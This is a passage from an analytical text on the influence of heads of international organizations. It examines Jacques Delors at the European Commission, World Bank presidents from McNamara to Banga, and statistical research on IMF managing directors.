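France and Germany arrived in Milan with their own draft treaty. Delors recalled in the interview that it resembled the Fouchet Plan, a French scheme from the early 1960s for co-operation between governments outside the Community's institutions. He told President François Mitterrand and Chancellor Helmut Kohl so, and says he "demolished" the draft. He then told the summit that governments could either abstain when they disliked a single-market law or change the treaty. The Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, unexpectedly called a vote on whether to hold a conference to negotiate treaty changes.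 Seven governments voted in favour, and Britain, Denmark and Greece voted against. The three could not block the conference because calling one needed only a simple majority.

The result was the Single European Act, which governments signed in February 1986 and which took effect in July 1987. It introduced qualified majority voting for most single-market laws, though not for taxation or the movement of people. It also covered the environment and aid to poorer regions, as Delors had wanted. He said the Commission had drafted 80 per cent of the text, but that figure is only a rough guide to its influence. Moravcsik found that Mitterrand, Kohl, Thatcher and their officials made the main bargains directly, and that in this phase the Commission did little more than an ordinary secretariat would.

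The Act did strengthen the Commission afterwards. Once a government could lose a vote, it had to negotiate over the Commission's text instead of refusing it. *Address given by Jacques Delors to the European Parliament* (1989) reports that governments had taken decisions on almost half the measures by the half-way point.

The economic gains are harder to credit to him. Delors cited 11 million new jobs between 1986 and 1992, but the world economy was growing and oil was cheap for much of that time. Agenda Pública, a Spanish policy journal, gives an estimate of nearly three million jobs created by the single market between 1992 and 2006.

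### The committee of central bankers

Delors prepared for monetary union while negotiating the single market. He wanted the Single European Act to mention monetary union, but Germany objected. By his account, he warned Kohl that a single market would lead others to raise the question of a single currency anyway, and told Thatcher that only this short passage was holding up the market she wanted. She answered, "Right, well, if that's all it is". Delors compared the passage to the white pebbles that Tom Thumb drops to find his way home. The passage committed nobody to a single currency, but monetary union was now in a treaty that all the governments had signed.

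The heads of government reaffirmed the goal at Hanover in June 1988 and set up a committee to propose steps towards it. Delors chaired it, and most of its members were governors of national central banks. Their support was valuable because they would have to run the system, and because the most sceptical of them, Karl Otto Pöhl of the Bundesbank, had great influence over German opinion.

The Delors Report of April 1989 set out three stages:

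- **Stage one.** Governments would remove the remaining controls on the movement of capital, co-ordinate their economic policies more closely and bring all their currencies into the existing exchange-rate system.
- **Stage two.** A new treaty would create a European system of central banks, which would gradually take over decisions from the national banks.
- **Stage three.** Governments would fix their exchange rates permanently and then replace their currencies with a single one. The European system would set monetary policy, and binding rules would limit national budget deficits.

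The committee proposed that the first stage start on 1 July 1990 but gave no dates for the other two. All its members, including Pöhl, signed the report.

Accounts differ on how much of this was Delors's work. George Ross, an American political scientist who studied Delors's staff from the inside, called the report "a Delors designer product" in a 1995 book. Moravcsik interviewed members of the committee, including Delors, and none could recall a significant proposal that Delors had made or vetoed. Most of the report's provisions came from the Werner Report, a 1970 plan for monetary union by a committee under Luxembourg's prime minister. According to Agenda Pública, Delors carefully built a consensus among governors who ranged from enthusiastic to hostile, rather than imposing his views.

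Building that consensus took skill, since Delors would have given Pöhl a reason to dissent if he had pressed for his own scheme. Hodson (2016), in *Jacques Delors*, describes him as committed to monetary union but vague about it, which may have helped. Dyson and Featherstone (1997), in *Jacques Delors and the relaunch of economic and monetary union*, drew on some 250 interviews and emphasized both his skill in brokering agreement and his influence on how others thought about the project. But Mitterrand and Kohl had already done much to settle the outcome. They had given the committee a mandate to work out how to reach monetary union, not to decide whether it was a good idea. According to Moravcsik, Pöhl saw at once that this made approval inevitable, and he almost resigned.

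### The bargain at Maastricht

The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2024) says the report very much shaped the treaty that governments negotiated at Maastricht in December 1991. The treaty kept the report's three stages. France got a deadline of January 1999 for starting the last stage. Germany got an independent central bank, much like the Bundesbank, and entry tests for inflation, interest rates, exchange rates, deficits and debt. Britain was allowed to stay out of the single currency.

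Delors lost most of the arguments over the terms. He sided with France and Italy against several German demands, including the explicit entry tests. Once it was clear there would be tests, he proposed adding long-term and youth unemployment to them. Spain, where unemployment was very high, refused, and Delors recalled that the Germans and Dutch were happy with that. He later called his inability to influence the terms his "greatest surprise" in the negotiations.

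He did even worse in the parallel talks on political union, which covered foreign policy, policing and the powers of the institutions. He stayed aloof at first, and by the time he joined in, some governments suspected the Commission of hiding information to promote a federal Europe. Luxembourg and then the Netherlands chaired the talks during 1991, with help from fewer than a dozen officials of the Council's secretariat. In September the Dutch, with Delors's encouragement, proposed a completely new and more federal text. Nearly all the other governments refused to discuss it, on a day that Brussels officials still call Black Monday.

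Delors wanted the treaty to have a single structure, like a tree with one trunk and several branches. Governments instead chose three separate pillars, and put foreign policy and policing in two where the Commission had little power. They also ignored his warning not to promise a common foreign policy when they could at best agree on occasional common measures. He called the result "organized schizophrenia" but had to support it.

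Delors suffered another large defeat in 1993, when he proposed a Europe-wide infrastructure programme funded by joint bonds. In 2012 he estimated that about 90 per cent of the plan had never been carried out. Milward, in *Delors Agonistes*, finds that the main emotion in Delors's memoirs is regret that the changes he achieved did not bring social justice.

### Moravcsik's case

Moravcsik looked for the influence of international officials in five negotiations: the Treaty of Rome in the 1950s, the common agricultural policy, the European Monetary System of the 1970s, the Single European Act and Maastricht. He chose treaty-level bargains because officials have no formal powers in them, so anything they achieve must come from persuasion.

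Moravcsik argued that an official can persuade governments by starting a discussion with a new proposal, mediating between them or mobilizing supporters outside them, but that each of these helps only if governments lack the information or ideas to do it themselves. He thought they rarely lacked either. The Commission had a few thousand professional staff, while governments had millions of employees, and ministers from the member states met dozens of times in six months. Governments with the most to gain from an agreement had good reason to draft proposals, and a small country could mediate.

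An official can be active and a treaty can succeed without the official having influenced it, so a researcher also has to check whether anyone else was doing the same work. When Moravcsik did this, he found that the officials' efforts were generally "late, redundant, futile, and sometimes even counterproductive". In the 1950s Jean Monnet, the French official often called the father of European integration, promoted an atomic energy agency and urged leaders to drop the common market. Roy Jenkins, Commission president in the late 1970s, put his own contribution to the Franco-German plan for the monetary system at less than a quarter. In the 1991 negotiations on monetary union, the Commission's papers were among a great many and often arrived after those of governments.

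The Single European Act is Moravcsik's one exception, the only case in which no government had put forward a detailed proposal close to the final agreement before the Commission and Parliament did. He explains this by domestic politics. Multinational firms had much to gain from a single market but had not organized to demand one. Ministries that regulated telecommunications or food had close ties to the companies they protected. No ministry was responsible for food standards, customs forms and public contracts together, so no minister had both the knowledge and the incentive to combine them. The Commission could combine them because it was small and dealt with all of them.

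Moravcsik limits the exception in two ways. He calls the Commission's influence secondary because it made an agreement quicker and broader but did not change which countries gained most. He also credits that influence to the institution rather than to Delors. Cockfield's predecessor, Karl-Heinz Narjes, had been working on a similar programme since 1981, and a group of members of the European Parliament had been organizing business support. Delors succeeded in 1985 but failed in 1991, which suggests to Moravcsik that circumstances made him look like a visionary.

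### Rival accounts and replies

Moravcsik was partly answering *1992: Recasting the European Bargain* (1989), in which Sandholtz and Zysman credited the single market to the Commission's leadership, with support from a coalition of multinational firms. They also gave weight to the decline of the United States relative to Japan and to the failure of national economic policies, so they did not claim that the Commission pushed reluctant governments into it. Their claim about business support is the weaker part of the argument. The European Roundtable of Industrialists, a group of heads of large companies, at first discouraged the Commission from pursuing the 1992 programme and backed it strongly only after governments had agreed to it.

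Ross, also writing before Moravcsik, held that Delors influenced "all the EMU levers which mattered" (EMU is economic and monetary union). His closeness to Delors's staff let him see how hard they worked and which tactics they used, including some that treaty texts do not record. But it gave him little view of what finance ministries would have done without them. Ken Endo's *The Presidency of the European Commission under Jacques Delors: The Politics of Shared Leadership* (1999) takes a middle position. Endo argues that Delors could lead only together with others, above all the heads of the large governments. This view fits the summits at Milan and Hanover well, but it makes Delors's own influence hard to isolate.

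Oran Young, a scholar of international environmental agreements, replied to Moravcsik that governments get stuck because they bluff, threaten and commit themselves to positions, and that a skilful third party can free them. He pointed to arms control and trade talks that dragged on for years. Moravcsik answered in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation* (1999) that such talks usually stall until domestic politics change. Nuclear arms talks, for example, moved quickly once Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet aims. Young's examples show that bargaining is slow, but they do not show that a mediator would have sped it up.

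Moravcsik's argument is weaker on two other points. He judges a negotiation efficient if nobody later identified a better deal that governments had missed, but people seldom notice agreements that nobody proposed. He also studies only treaties, which leaves out the everyday laws for which the Commission has its strongest power. He acknowledges this second limit, and warns that his findings may not apply to organizations with nearly two hundred members, many of which have small civil services and little experience of negotiating with each other. The head of such an organization may have more room to supply ideas than Delors had among twelve well-staffed governments.

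### Would it have happened without Delors?

Some liberalization of European markets would probably have happened without Delors. Britain wanted it, France had turned away from state-led expansion in 1983, and Wisse Dekker, head of the Dutch company Philips, had published his own five-year plan before the White Paper. Without the Commission, though, governments would probably have removed barriers piecemeal and more slowly. Moravcsik himself doubts that such a broad programme would have emerged as quickly or as thoroughly without it.

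Whether the programme needed Delors in particular is less certain. Thorn's Commission had similar plans and made no progress with them, but governments were less ready to act in his time, and the dispute over Britain's budget contribution was not settled until June 1984. Delors himself chose the one project that all ten governments would accept, gave it to Thatcher's own nominee and insisted that the voting rule change with it. Another competent president might have chosen the same project. Insisting on the new voting rule was less obvious and probably made the most difference.

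Monetary union looks less dependent on Delors. France wanted a say in the monetary decisions that the Bundesbank was making for everyone, Kohl was willing to give up the German mark in return for closer union, and the basic design was almost twenty years old. After the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, Kohl also had to reassure his neighbours about a united Germany. Someone else could have chaired the committee that planned the union, though Delors probably helped it to produce a unanimous report in ten months, which made it harder for the Bundesbank to oppose the plan later. But the terms agreed at Maastricht were largely Germany's, and Delors had argued against some of them.

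### More control over the Commission, less over its proposals

Delors had little formal authority over the other commissioners. Governments chose them, he had to negotiate over their portfolios, and he could not dismiss them. He dominated them through his energy, a formidable private office under Pascal Lamy, and good relations with Kohl and Mitterrand.

Later treaties changed this. From 1999 the Commission had to work under its president's political guidance, and governments needed the president's agreement to their nominees. From 2003 the president could move commissioners between portfolios and, with the other commissioners' approval, make one resign. Since 2009 the president has not needed that approval. In 2014 Jean-Claude Juncker added a layer of vice-presidents who could stop a commissioner's proposal from reaching the full Commission.

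Ursula von der Leyen, a former German defence minister who became president in December 2019, has used these powers more fully than anyone before her. She runs the Commission through a small circle of advisers, and commissioners have complained of learning about major decisions late. In September 2024 the French commissioner Thierry Breton, who had criticized her in public, resigned. He said she had asked France to replace him in return for a more important portfolio. France nominated someone else. Delors, by contrast, had accepted both the commissioner Thatcher chose and the portfolio she wanted him to have.

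Crises added to von der Leyen's influence. In May 2020 she proposed a recovery fund of 750 billion euros, financed by joint borrowing on a scale that governments had always rejected. But France and Germany had suggested a 500-billion-euro fund nine days earlier, so Moravcsik's objection applies to her as well. The Commission also bought COVID-19 vaccines for all the member states, and she dealt personally with the head of Pfizer. In May 2025 an EU court ruled that the Commission had not credibly explained why it failed to produce their text messages.

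The Commission's right to propose laws has become less valuable since Delors. The European Parliament now decides most laws jointly with the Council. When the two negotiate a final compromise in a conciliation committee, ministers can accept changes by qualified majority even if the Commission objects. The president can still hold back or withdraw a proposal, as von der Leyen did in February 2024 with a law to halve pesticide use, after farmers protested across Europe.

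Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but four attempts between July 2025 and January 2026 fell far short. Governments have been the bigger obstacle. In late 2025 von der Leyen pressed them to finance Ukraine with a loan based on frozen Russian assets. Belgium, where most of the assets were held, feared it would have to repay Russia if the plan went wrong. In December the heads of government chose instead to borrow 90 billion euros jointly, an alternative the Commission had also proposed.

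## Redirecting money and staff: presidents of the World Bank

When Jacques Delors asked governments in 1993 to pay for infrastructure with joint bonds, they refused. The World Bank, by contrast, has sold bonds to private investors since 1947 and lent the proceeds to governments for development. Its president, by custom an American, can therefore direct money as well as make proposals. The president also organizes a large professional staff, sets lending targets and chairs the board that approves loans.

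Several presidents have used these powers to try to give the Bank a new purpose. The Bank's accounts show what it lent, to whom and for what, so they are better evidence of whether these presidents succeeded than the presidents' speeches are.

### How the president gets money and directs staff

The World Bank president's powers look modest in the *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, the treaty of the Bank's main lending arm. Executive directors represent the member governments, whose votes depend mainly on how many shares they hold. The directors select the president and can end the appointment at any time. The president chairs their meetings but votes only to break a tie. The president also organizes, appoints and dismisses the staff, subject to the directors' general control. This authority over staff matters more than a vote, because staff spend months or years preparing a loan before the directors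 see it, and the directors hardly ever reject one.

Governments have paid in only a small part of the Bank's capital and have promised to pay the rest if the Bank cannot pay its creditors. Investors therefore accept a low rate of interest on the Bank's bonds, and the Bank lends the money at a slightly higher rate. Peterson (2021), in *The Influence of Borrower Governments on Defining World Bank Loan Conditions*, argues that selling bonds has made the Bank's managers more independent of its main shareholders, especially as the Bank has sold bonds in more countries and currencies.

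Governments still limit what presidents can do. The Bank needs a country's approval to raise money in its market, and its loans may not exceed its capital and reserves, so to keep growing it must eventually ask members for more capital. The International Development Association (IDA), the branch that lends to the poorest countries on very easy terms, relies on contributions that governments renegotiate about every three years. Peterson notes that the Bank's leaders were at first unenthusiastic about IDA because they feared losing autonomy in these negotiations.

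The United States is the largest shareholder, with about 16 per cent of the votes in the main lending arm today. It cannot defeat an ordinary loan alone, but it can delay new capital and money for IDA.

### McNamara and the growth of lending, 1968–1981

Robert McNamara had run the Ford Motor Company and then the US Defense Department during the Vietnam War. When he arrived at the Bank in April 1968, he asked his managers to list every project the Bank should undertake, regardless of financial or political constraints. He turned the list into a five-year plan, and that September he proposed to double the Bank's lending.

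When McNamara made this promise, the Bank was short of cash, talks on IDA's funding had stalled, and the US Treasury was refusing to let the Bank sell large bond issues in the American market, according to the World Bank's *Robert S. McNamara*. He hired a new treasurer, Eugene Rotberg, and looked for money elsewhere, including central banks, European pension funds, Germany, Japan and Kuwait. The US government could block bond sales in the American market, but it had no such veto over what the Bank raised from German or Japanese investors in their own currencies. Euromoney's *The World Bank* reports that the Bank's debt grew from about $3 billion, mostly in dollars, to nearly $28 billion in 17 currencies.

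Annual lending commitments rose from about $1 billion in 1968 to over $13 billion in the 1981 financial year. American consumer prices rose to about two and a half times their 1968 level, so commitments grew roughly fivefold in real terms. The staff grew from 1,600 to 5,700.

Some of this growth would probably have happened under another president. *The McNamara Bank and Its Legacy, 1968-1987* (Milobsky and Galambos, 1995) points out that the Bank was already successful by almost any standards but McNamara's. His predecessor, George Woods, had also wanted richer countries to give more aid. After the oil price rise of 1973, oil exporters had money to invest and importers needed loans, which would have pushed any president to lend more. The best evidence of McNamara's own influence comes from his first five years, before the oil money arrived, when he aimed to triple net borrowing and roughly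 quadrupled it.

### The Nairobi speech and the turn to poverty

In *Address to the Board of Governors*, McNamara (1973) told finance ministers in Nairobi that growth was not reaching the poor. About 800 million people, some 40 per cent of the population of the Bank's developing member countries, lived on around 30 cents a day in what he called "absolute poverty". He argued that governments failed to see this partly because they measured progress by total national income. In a typical developing country, the richest 40 per cent received 75 per cent of that income. If their incomes rose by 10 per cent and nobody else's rose, the country would report growth of 7.5 per cent.

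Most of the poor lived in the countryside, so Robert McNamara proposed to help small farmers with credit, water, technical advice and land reform. He wanted output on small farms to be growing by 5 per cent a year by 1985, twice the recent rate. He admitted that nobody had very clear answers about how to reach more than 100 million farms. The Bank would lend $22 billion over the next five years, 40 per cent more in real terms than in the previous five.

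McNamara had begun to redirect money before he gave the speech. He reported that in his first five years the Bank had quadrupled its lending for agriculture and tripled its lending for education, while total lending had grown by a factor of 2.3. Agriculture's share of lending had therefore risen by about 70 per cent and education's by about 30 per cent. But little of the money was reaching the subsistence farmers he discussed in the speech. He said that in more than 25 years the Bank had devoted less than $1 billion of its $25 billion in lending directly to raising their productivity.

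After Nairobi, three out of four agricultural projects included something for small farmers. According to the World Bank, millions of people benefited, but landless labourers gained indirectly at best, and progress was slowest in sub-Saharan Africa, where people needed it most. Land reform depended on governments whose supporters often owned the land. Because McNamara relied on governments, the Bank also overlooked coercion, such as Tanzania's forced collectivization of farmers.

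### What Washington wanted from McNamara

The US government wanted a Bank that supported its foreign policy and did not cost too much. "The US treated the Bank as though it were a US institution," McNamara said later, in an interview that Euromoney quotes, "and I just didn't accept that." He negotiated a development fund with the Shah of Iran that oil exporters would have financed and controlled, but the US blocked it. He spent years persuading the US and other governments to increase the Bank's capital, and got $40 billion in 1979. In April 1980 he flew to Beijing to discuss China's membership, although the US Treasury Secretary opposed the trip, and China took its seat the next month.

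In 1979, Congress threatened to withhold the American contribution to IDA, and McNamara gave in. He assured a congressman in writing that the Bank would make no loans to Vietnam in the coming financial year. He could find other buyers for the Bank's bonds more easily than he could replace the United States, IDA's largest donor.

### Whether the targets rewarded volume over quality

In 1972 McNamara reorganized the Bank and gave regional vice-presidents the resources to meet agreed lending targets. Managers would know within a year if they had missed a target, but a badly planned irrigation scheme might go unnoticed for a decade. Many staff thought the Bank was sacrificing quality to quantity. McNamara denied it, and staff did spend more time appraising projects than before. He also set up a unit to evaluate the results.

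The strongest evidence for the staff's complaint came from a review of the Bank's projects that a later president, Lewis Preston, asked a vice-president, Willi Wapenhans, to lead in 1992. The Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank* reports that the share of projects with major problems had risen from 11 per cent in 1981 to 20 per cent in 1991, and that Wapenhans blamed an "approval culture" for much of this. Probe International, a group that campaigns against such lending, quotes his finding in *Export Credit* (1995) that staff treated appraisals as "marketing devices" for getting loans approved and winning recognition.

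Only 11 per cent of projects were in serious trouble in the year McNamara left. The deterioration came under his successors, during a debt crisis that left many borrowers unable to pay their share of the costs, so these figures do not show that his projects were bad. But he had built the incentives that Wapenhans described, and they were hard to remove. The Bank responded with new ratings of project design and supervision, yet its Independent Evaluation Group later found that staff still advanced their careers by taking projects to the board.

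### Wolfensohn: corruption and the Strategic Compact, 1995–2005

James Wolfensohn, an Australian-born investment banker, became president in 1995. The Bank's Articles forbid political activity, and staff had treated corruption as a political subject. In remarks published by the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, Wolfensohn recalled that people inside the Bank called it the "c-word". At the annual meetings on 1 October 1996, he spoke of "the cancer of corruption". According to the World Bank's *President James Wolfensohn gives his "Cancer of Corruption" speech*, no previous president had publicly treated corruption as a development issue. By presenting it as an economic problem, he brought it within the Bank's mandate without asking governments to amend the Articles.

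He had also prepared to act on the speech. An internal World Bank memorandum shows that it was part of a three-year programme that included help for governments that wanted to fight corruption. Two days after the speech, he promised to cancel any project in which the Bank found corruption, as the Los Angeles Times' *World Bank Steps Up Attack on Global Corruption* (1996) reported. The Bank later set up an investigations department and published the names of firms it had barred from its contracts.

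His Comprehensive Development Framework of 1999 was more ambitious and much vaguer. Each government was to lead the planning of its own long-term development, from courts to roads, and donors were to fit their aid into that plan. A large table would show who was doing what. About a dozen countries tried it. The name soon fell out of use, but part of the idea survived because the Bank and the IMF tied it to debt relief. From late 1999, poor countries that wanted relief had to write a national strategy for reducing poverty. Critics questioned how much control governments really had over strategies that needed the approval of both lenders.

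Wolfensohn tried to change how staff worked through an internal reform, the Strategic Compact of 1997 to 2001. The directors gave him an extra $250 million for it. He moved many country directors out of Washington and gave them budgets to buy specialists' time. Pedro Alba, a Bank official for 32 years, told Euromoney that staff had tended to think they knew better than the client, and that this changed. The average number of policy conditions per loan also fell, from 35 in the late 1980s to 12 by 2005.

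*Bridging the Rationalist-Constructivist Divide* (Nielson, Tierney and Weaver, 2006) examines four parts of the Compact to explain why some reforms of the Bank work and others do not. It distinguishes what staff expect to be rewarded for from what they consider proper conduct. A president can change the rewards through budgets, hiring and promotion, but ideas of proper conduct consist of habits and professional beliefs. The paper concludes that a reform's outcome depends on whether reformers disrupt both. For example, an order to listen to villagers would achieve little if managers still promoted people for lending quickly. New promotion rules might also achieve little if economists thought that listening to villagers was not real economics.

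This fits the Compact's uneven results. Wolfensohn changed where country directors worked and who controlled their budgets, and attitudes to borrowers also seem to have changed. He did not remove the pressure to get loans approved, so that part of the culture persisted, as it had under Preston. *Our poverty is a world full of dreams*, another study of the Compact, likewise describes organizational culture as friction that slows reform. Jonathan Pincus, writing about the Bank's agricultural lending, quotes the economist Gustav Ranis, who saw "two separate circulatory systems" in the Bank. The president's office and the researchers produced ideas in one, while the lending departments kept projects moving in the other.

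The US government generally supported Wolfensohn on corruption. American firms already faced prosecution at home for bribing foreign officials and wanted their competitors to follow similar rules. The government was less tolerant of criticism of its economic policies. In 2000 Ravi Kanbur resigned as editor of the Bank's main annual report. The Bretton Woods Project's *The power of World Bank knowledge* (2000) cites press accounts that Larry Summers, the US Treasury Secretary, had insisted on a less negative description of globalization. George W. Bush's administration later wanted up to half of the aid for the poorest countries to be grants instead of loans. In 2002 donors agreed that grants would make up about a fifth of the money from IDA, the Bank's fund for those countries.

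### Kim's reorganization, 2012–2019

Jim Yong Kim, an American physician, set the Bank the goal of nearly ending extreme poverty by 2030. In July 2014 he moved most of its specialists out of the regional departments and into 14 "Global Practices", each covering a subject such as water, education or energy. This would make it easier for an expert on Peruvian schools to help in Kenya. But the regional vice-presidents, whom McNamara had made responsible for lending, lost control of the specialists they needed.

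Kim was also cutting costs by $400 million, and staff protested openly. His finance director, Bertrand Badré, told Euromoney that critics called this a 20 per cent cut when it was closer to 8 per cent. Staff were also angry that Badré had been offered a bonus while colleagues feared for their jobs. The Independent Evaluation Group found that the practices competed with each other for new business, which Kim had not intended. He left in early 2019, more than three years before his second term was due to end. His successor, David Malpass, made the practices' managers in each region answer to the regional vice-presidents again.

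Kim had changed the organization chart more than the criteria for promoting staff. He did better where large shareholders shared his aims. The Obama administration, which had nominated him, wanted the Bank to lend less for coal, and in 2013 the Bank restricted such loans to rare cases. In 2018 he obtained $13 billion of new capital with the Trump administration's support, after the Bank agreed to charge richer borrowers more and to restrain salaries.

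### Banga, nuclear power and jobs

Ajay Banga, an Indian-born American who had run Mastercard, became president in June 2023. No other country had nominated a candidate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Selecting the World Bank President*. Joe Biden's administration wanted the Bank to lend more from its existing capital and do more about climate change, so Banga promised to devote 45 per cent of annual financing to climate-related work. After Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Bank to concentrate on growth and to finance gas and nuclear power as well as renewable energy.

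In June 2025 the board agreed to end the Bank's ban on financing nuclear power. The Bank had made only one nuclear loan, to Italy in 1959, and Kim had said in 2013 that it did not do nuclear energy. Banga said the Bank would start by helping countries extend the lives of existing reactors and improve their grids, and he signed a co-operation agreement with Rafael Grossi of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Banga had argued for the change, but it also suited the Bank's largest shareholder, and a new German government had dropped its predecessor's opposition. Another president could probably have got the same decision that summer, and Banga would have struggled to get it two years earlier.

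His emphasis on jobs is more his own, since he was already promoting it under Biden. He often says that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade or so, and that those countries are on course to create only about 420 million jobs. He wants the Bank to concentrate on sectors that employ many people, such as farming, tourism and health care. It will be hard to tell from the accounts whether this redirects any money, because almost any road, clinic or power line can be counted as creating jobs.

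### What outlasts a president

McNamara's poverty programme changed where the Bank's money went. Agriculture, which was at its centre, received around 30 per cent of the Bank's lending by the time he left. Later presidents did not keep up the spending, and by 2000 agriculture's share had fallen below 10 per cent. Many rural projects had performed poorly, food prices had fallen, and the Reagan administration preferred loans that encouraged free markets.

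McNamara's structural adjustment loans were much less celebrated but did better in the 1980s. He introduced them near the end of his presidency to give governments money in return for changes in economic policy. Some directors disliked this intrusion and agreed only after the Bank assured them the programme would be short-lived, but it became a major part of the Bank's lending for the next decade. Indebted governments needed cash quickly, the US Treasury liked the conditions, and staff could lend a large sum without waiting for a dam or other project to be built.

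A new mission is therefore more likely to last when borrowers want the loans, staff can advance their careers by making them, and large shareholders are willing to pay. A president can also help a mission last by creating something that a successor would have to abolish. Wolfensohn's work on corruption left the Bank with investigators and a public list of barred firms, and both survived the forced resignation of his successor, Paul Wolfowitz, in 2007. In 2012, seven years after Wolfensohn had left, the Bank cancelled a $1.2 billion loan for a bridge in Bangladesh over allegations of bribery, even though it rewards lending. A Canadian court later acquitted the executives accused in the case.

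## What systematic research finds about when heads matter

Robert McNamara, Jacques Delors and Dag Hammarskjöld are well known partly because their organizations changed while they were in charge. Anyone who studied only such people would overestimate how much heads matter. Since about 2000, a few political scientists have tried to avoid this by using statistics to compare many decisions or many officials. They have found signs that individuals make a difference, but the evidence is better for officials below the head than for heads.

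### Why a head's influence is hard to measure

Governments do not choose executive heads at random, so researchers cannot test a head's effect as they would test a drug, by random assignment. If governments choose a reformer when they already want reform, the changes that follow will look like the reformer's work. *The appointment of executive heads in UN treaty-based organizations*, a statistical study of these choices, models appointment as the result of three organizational factors, one national factor and two personal ones.

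There are also few heads to compare. The UN has had nine Secretaries-General in eighty years, and each faced different governments and different wars. Any difference between Kofi Annan's record and that of his successor, Ban Ki-moon, could be due to the decades in which they served rather than to the men themselves.

Researchers can sometimes study changes of leader that happen almost at random. In 2005 the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken examined national leaders who had died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. They found that economic growth changed afterwards, mainly in autocracies. Some executive heads have also died in office, including Albert Thomas, Hammarskjöld and Yukiya Amano, but there are too few of them, and their organizations differ too much, for the same method to work well.

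The chair of the EU's Council is also assigned almost at random, because member states take turns on a timetable fixed years in advance. *Partisan Technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard 2021) cites a study which found that developing countries received considerably more aid when their former colonizer held the chair. This is good evidence that a chair can influence decisions. But the chair represents a national government, and governments seldom choose executive heads by timetable.

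### Whether ambitious people make ambitious heads

Robert Cox's claim that executive leadership drives the growth of international organizations assumes that some heads try harder than others to expand them. Kille and Scully tested this assumption in *Executive heads and the role of intergovernmental organizations* (2003). They studied six UN Secretaries-General and four presidents of the European Commission, and inferred each leader's characteristics from how he answered questions. Psychologists call this method "assessment at a distance" and use it for people who would never agree to take a personality test.

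Kille and Scully used historical accounts to measure the heads' behaviour separately from their leadership style. Heads who scored higher for an "expansionist" style were generally more willing to try to raise the status of their organizations. The separation was a sensible precaution, because a researcher who knew a head's reputation might otherwise read ambition into his answers.

But with a sample of only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 (where 1 is a perfect match) to pass the usual test for chance. Circumstances could also explain both measurements, since a head whose member states want a more active organization may speak more boldly and do more. And Kille and Scully measured heads' willingness to try, not their success. Delors was ambitious in both 1985 and 1991, but he got much more of what he wanted in 1985.

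### The politics of the IMF's managing directors

Copelovitch and Rickard tested whether the managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) affects its decisions. The IMF lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign debts, and usually asks them to change their policies in return. Some of these conditions affect workers, for example by cutting public-sector wages or pensions, or making it easier to dismiss staff. Copelovitch and Rickard expected left-wing managing directors to ask for fewer such conditions.

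The study covers up to 197 loans to 63 countries between 1983 and 2012, excluding the IMF's cheap loans to the poorest countries. To measure a managing director's politics, it uses the last manifesto the director's party published before the appointment and calculates the share that supported left-wing economic policies. It counts the labour conditions in each loan in three ways: all conditions, only binding ones, and a total that gives stricter conditions more weight.

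On all three counts, loans had fewer labour conditions under managing directors with higher left-wing scores. The coefficient was −0.263 for all conditions, −0.415 for binding ones and −0.282 for the weighted total. The models use logarithms, so −0.263 means that each extra point on the left-wing scale went with about 23 per cent fewer labour conditions. If every loan were separate evidence, the results for all conditions and for the weighted total would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The result for binding conditions misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

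The effect may be too large to believe. Copelovitch and Rickard compare Christine Lagarde, a French conservative who scored 7.23, with Michel Camdessus, a French Socialist who scored 13.04, and write that moving from her score to his reduces the predicted number of labour conditions from 4.01 to 2.48. But that drop of 1.53 is exactly the coefficient multiplied by the gap between the two scores, so the figures seem to be logarithms of the number of conditions, which the article presents as the numbers themselves. If so, the model implies a fall of about 78 per cent. IMF staff draft these conditions, borrowers negotiate over them and an executive board approves them, so it would be surprising if one person's politics mattered that much. The scores may reflect other differences between the managing directors' terms.

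A managing director could plausibly have some effect by chairing the board, which rarely votes, and summing up what it has agreed. The managing director also appoints senior staff, and junior staff who want promotion have reason to anticipate what their superiors would like. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, a Socialist who took over in 2007, brought in Olivier Blanchard as chief economist, knowing that Blanchard shared his support for government spending in recessions.

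Greece's two rescue loans fit the argument, though the change of head may not explain the difference between them. The 2010 loan, under Strauss-Kahn, had four labour conditions, none of them binding. The 2012 loan, under Lagarde, had eleven, and labour conditions made up 41 per cent of all its binding conditions. Greece was also in deeper trouble by 2012, and discussions about the second loan had begun while Strauss-Kahn was still in office.

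### Whether the managing director was only following the shareholders

The IMF's largest shareholders strongly influence the choice of managing director. If right-wing governments choose a right-wing managing director and also want tough labour conditions, the managing director may have no independent influence on those conditions. Copelovitch and Rickard tested this possibility for the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France together, so their test does not isolate American influence.

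Copelovitch and Rickard first predicted the managing director's ideology from the politics of the five governments, whether the previous managing director was French, how long that person had served, and the number of banking crises around the world. They then used the predicted ideology to explain the labour conditions in loans. Each point further left in predicted ideology was associated with 0.40 fewer labour conditions per loan, 0.28 fewer binding ones and a weighted total 0.81 lower. All three results were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. They concluded that the managing director partly acts for the shareholders but also has some independent influence.

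This conclusion is doubtful, because the method works only if the factors used to predict a managing director's ideology affect loan conditions solely through that ideology. Right-wing governments can also press for tougher conditions directly, through their representatives on the board, and the method would then misattribute their influence to the managing director. Banking crises probably affect conditions directly too, and Copelovitch and Rickard's earlier models allow for this. Their results passed the standard checks, but those checks can miss a flaw that all the predictors share.

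Strauss-Kahn's conduct during the euro crisis is better evidence that a managing director can hold independent views. He privately pressed for debt relief for Greece against the wishes of the German and French finance ministries. He also wanted Irish bondholders to take losses, which the United States opposed. He lost both arguments, although Greece got debt relief in 2012, after he had left.

Copelovitch and Rickard are careful about cause and effect. They note that they could not assign managing directors at random, and they call the analysis a "plausibility probe".

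### Why six heads are a small sample

The 197 loans in this study were made under only six managing directors: Jacques de Larosière, Camdessus, Horst Köhler, Rodrigo de Rato, Strauss-Kahn and Lagarde. Only Camdessus and Strauss-Kahn came from left-wing parties.

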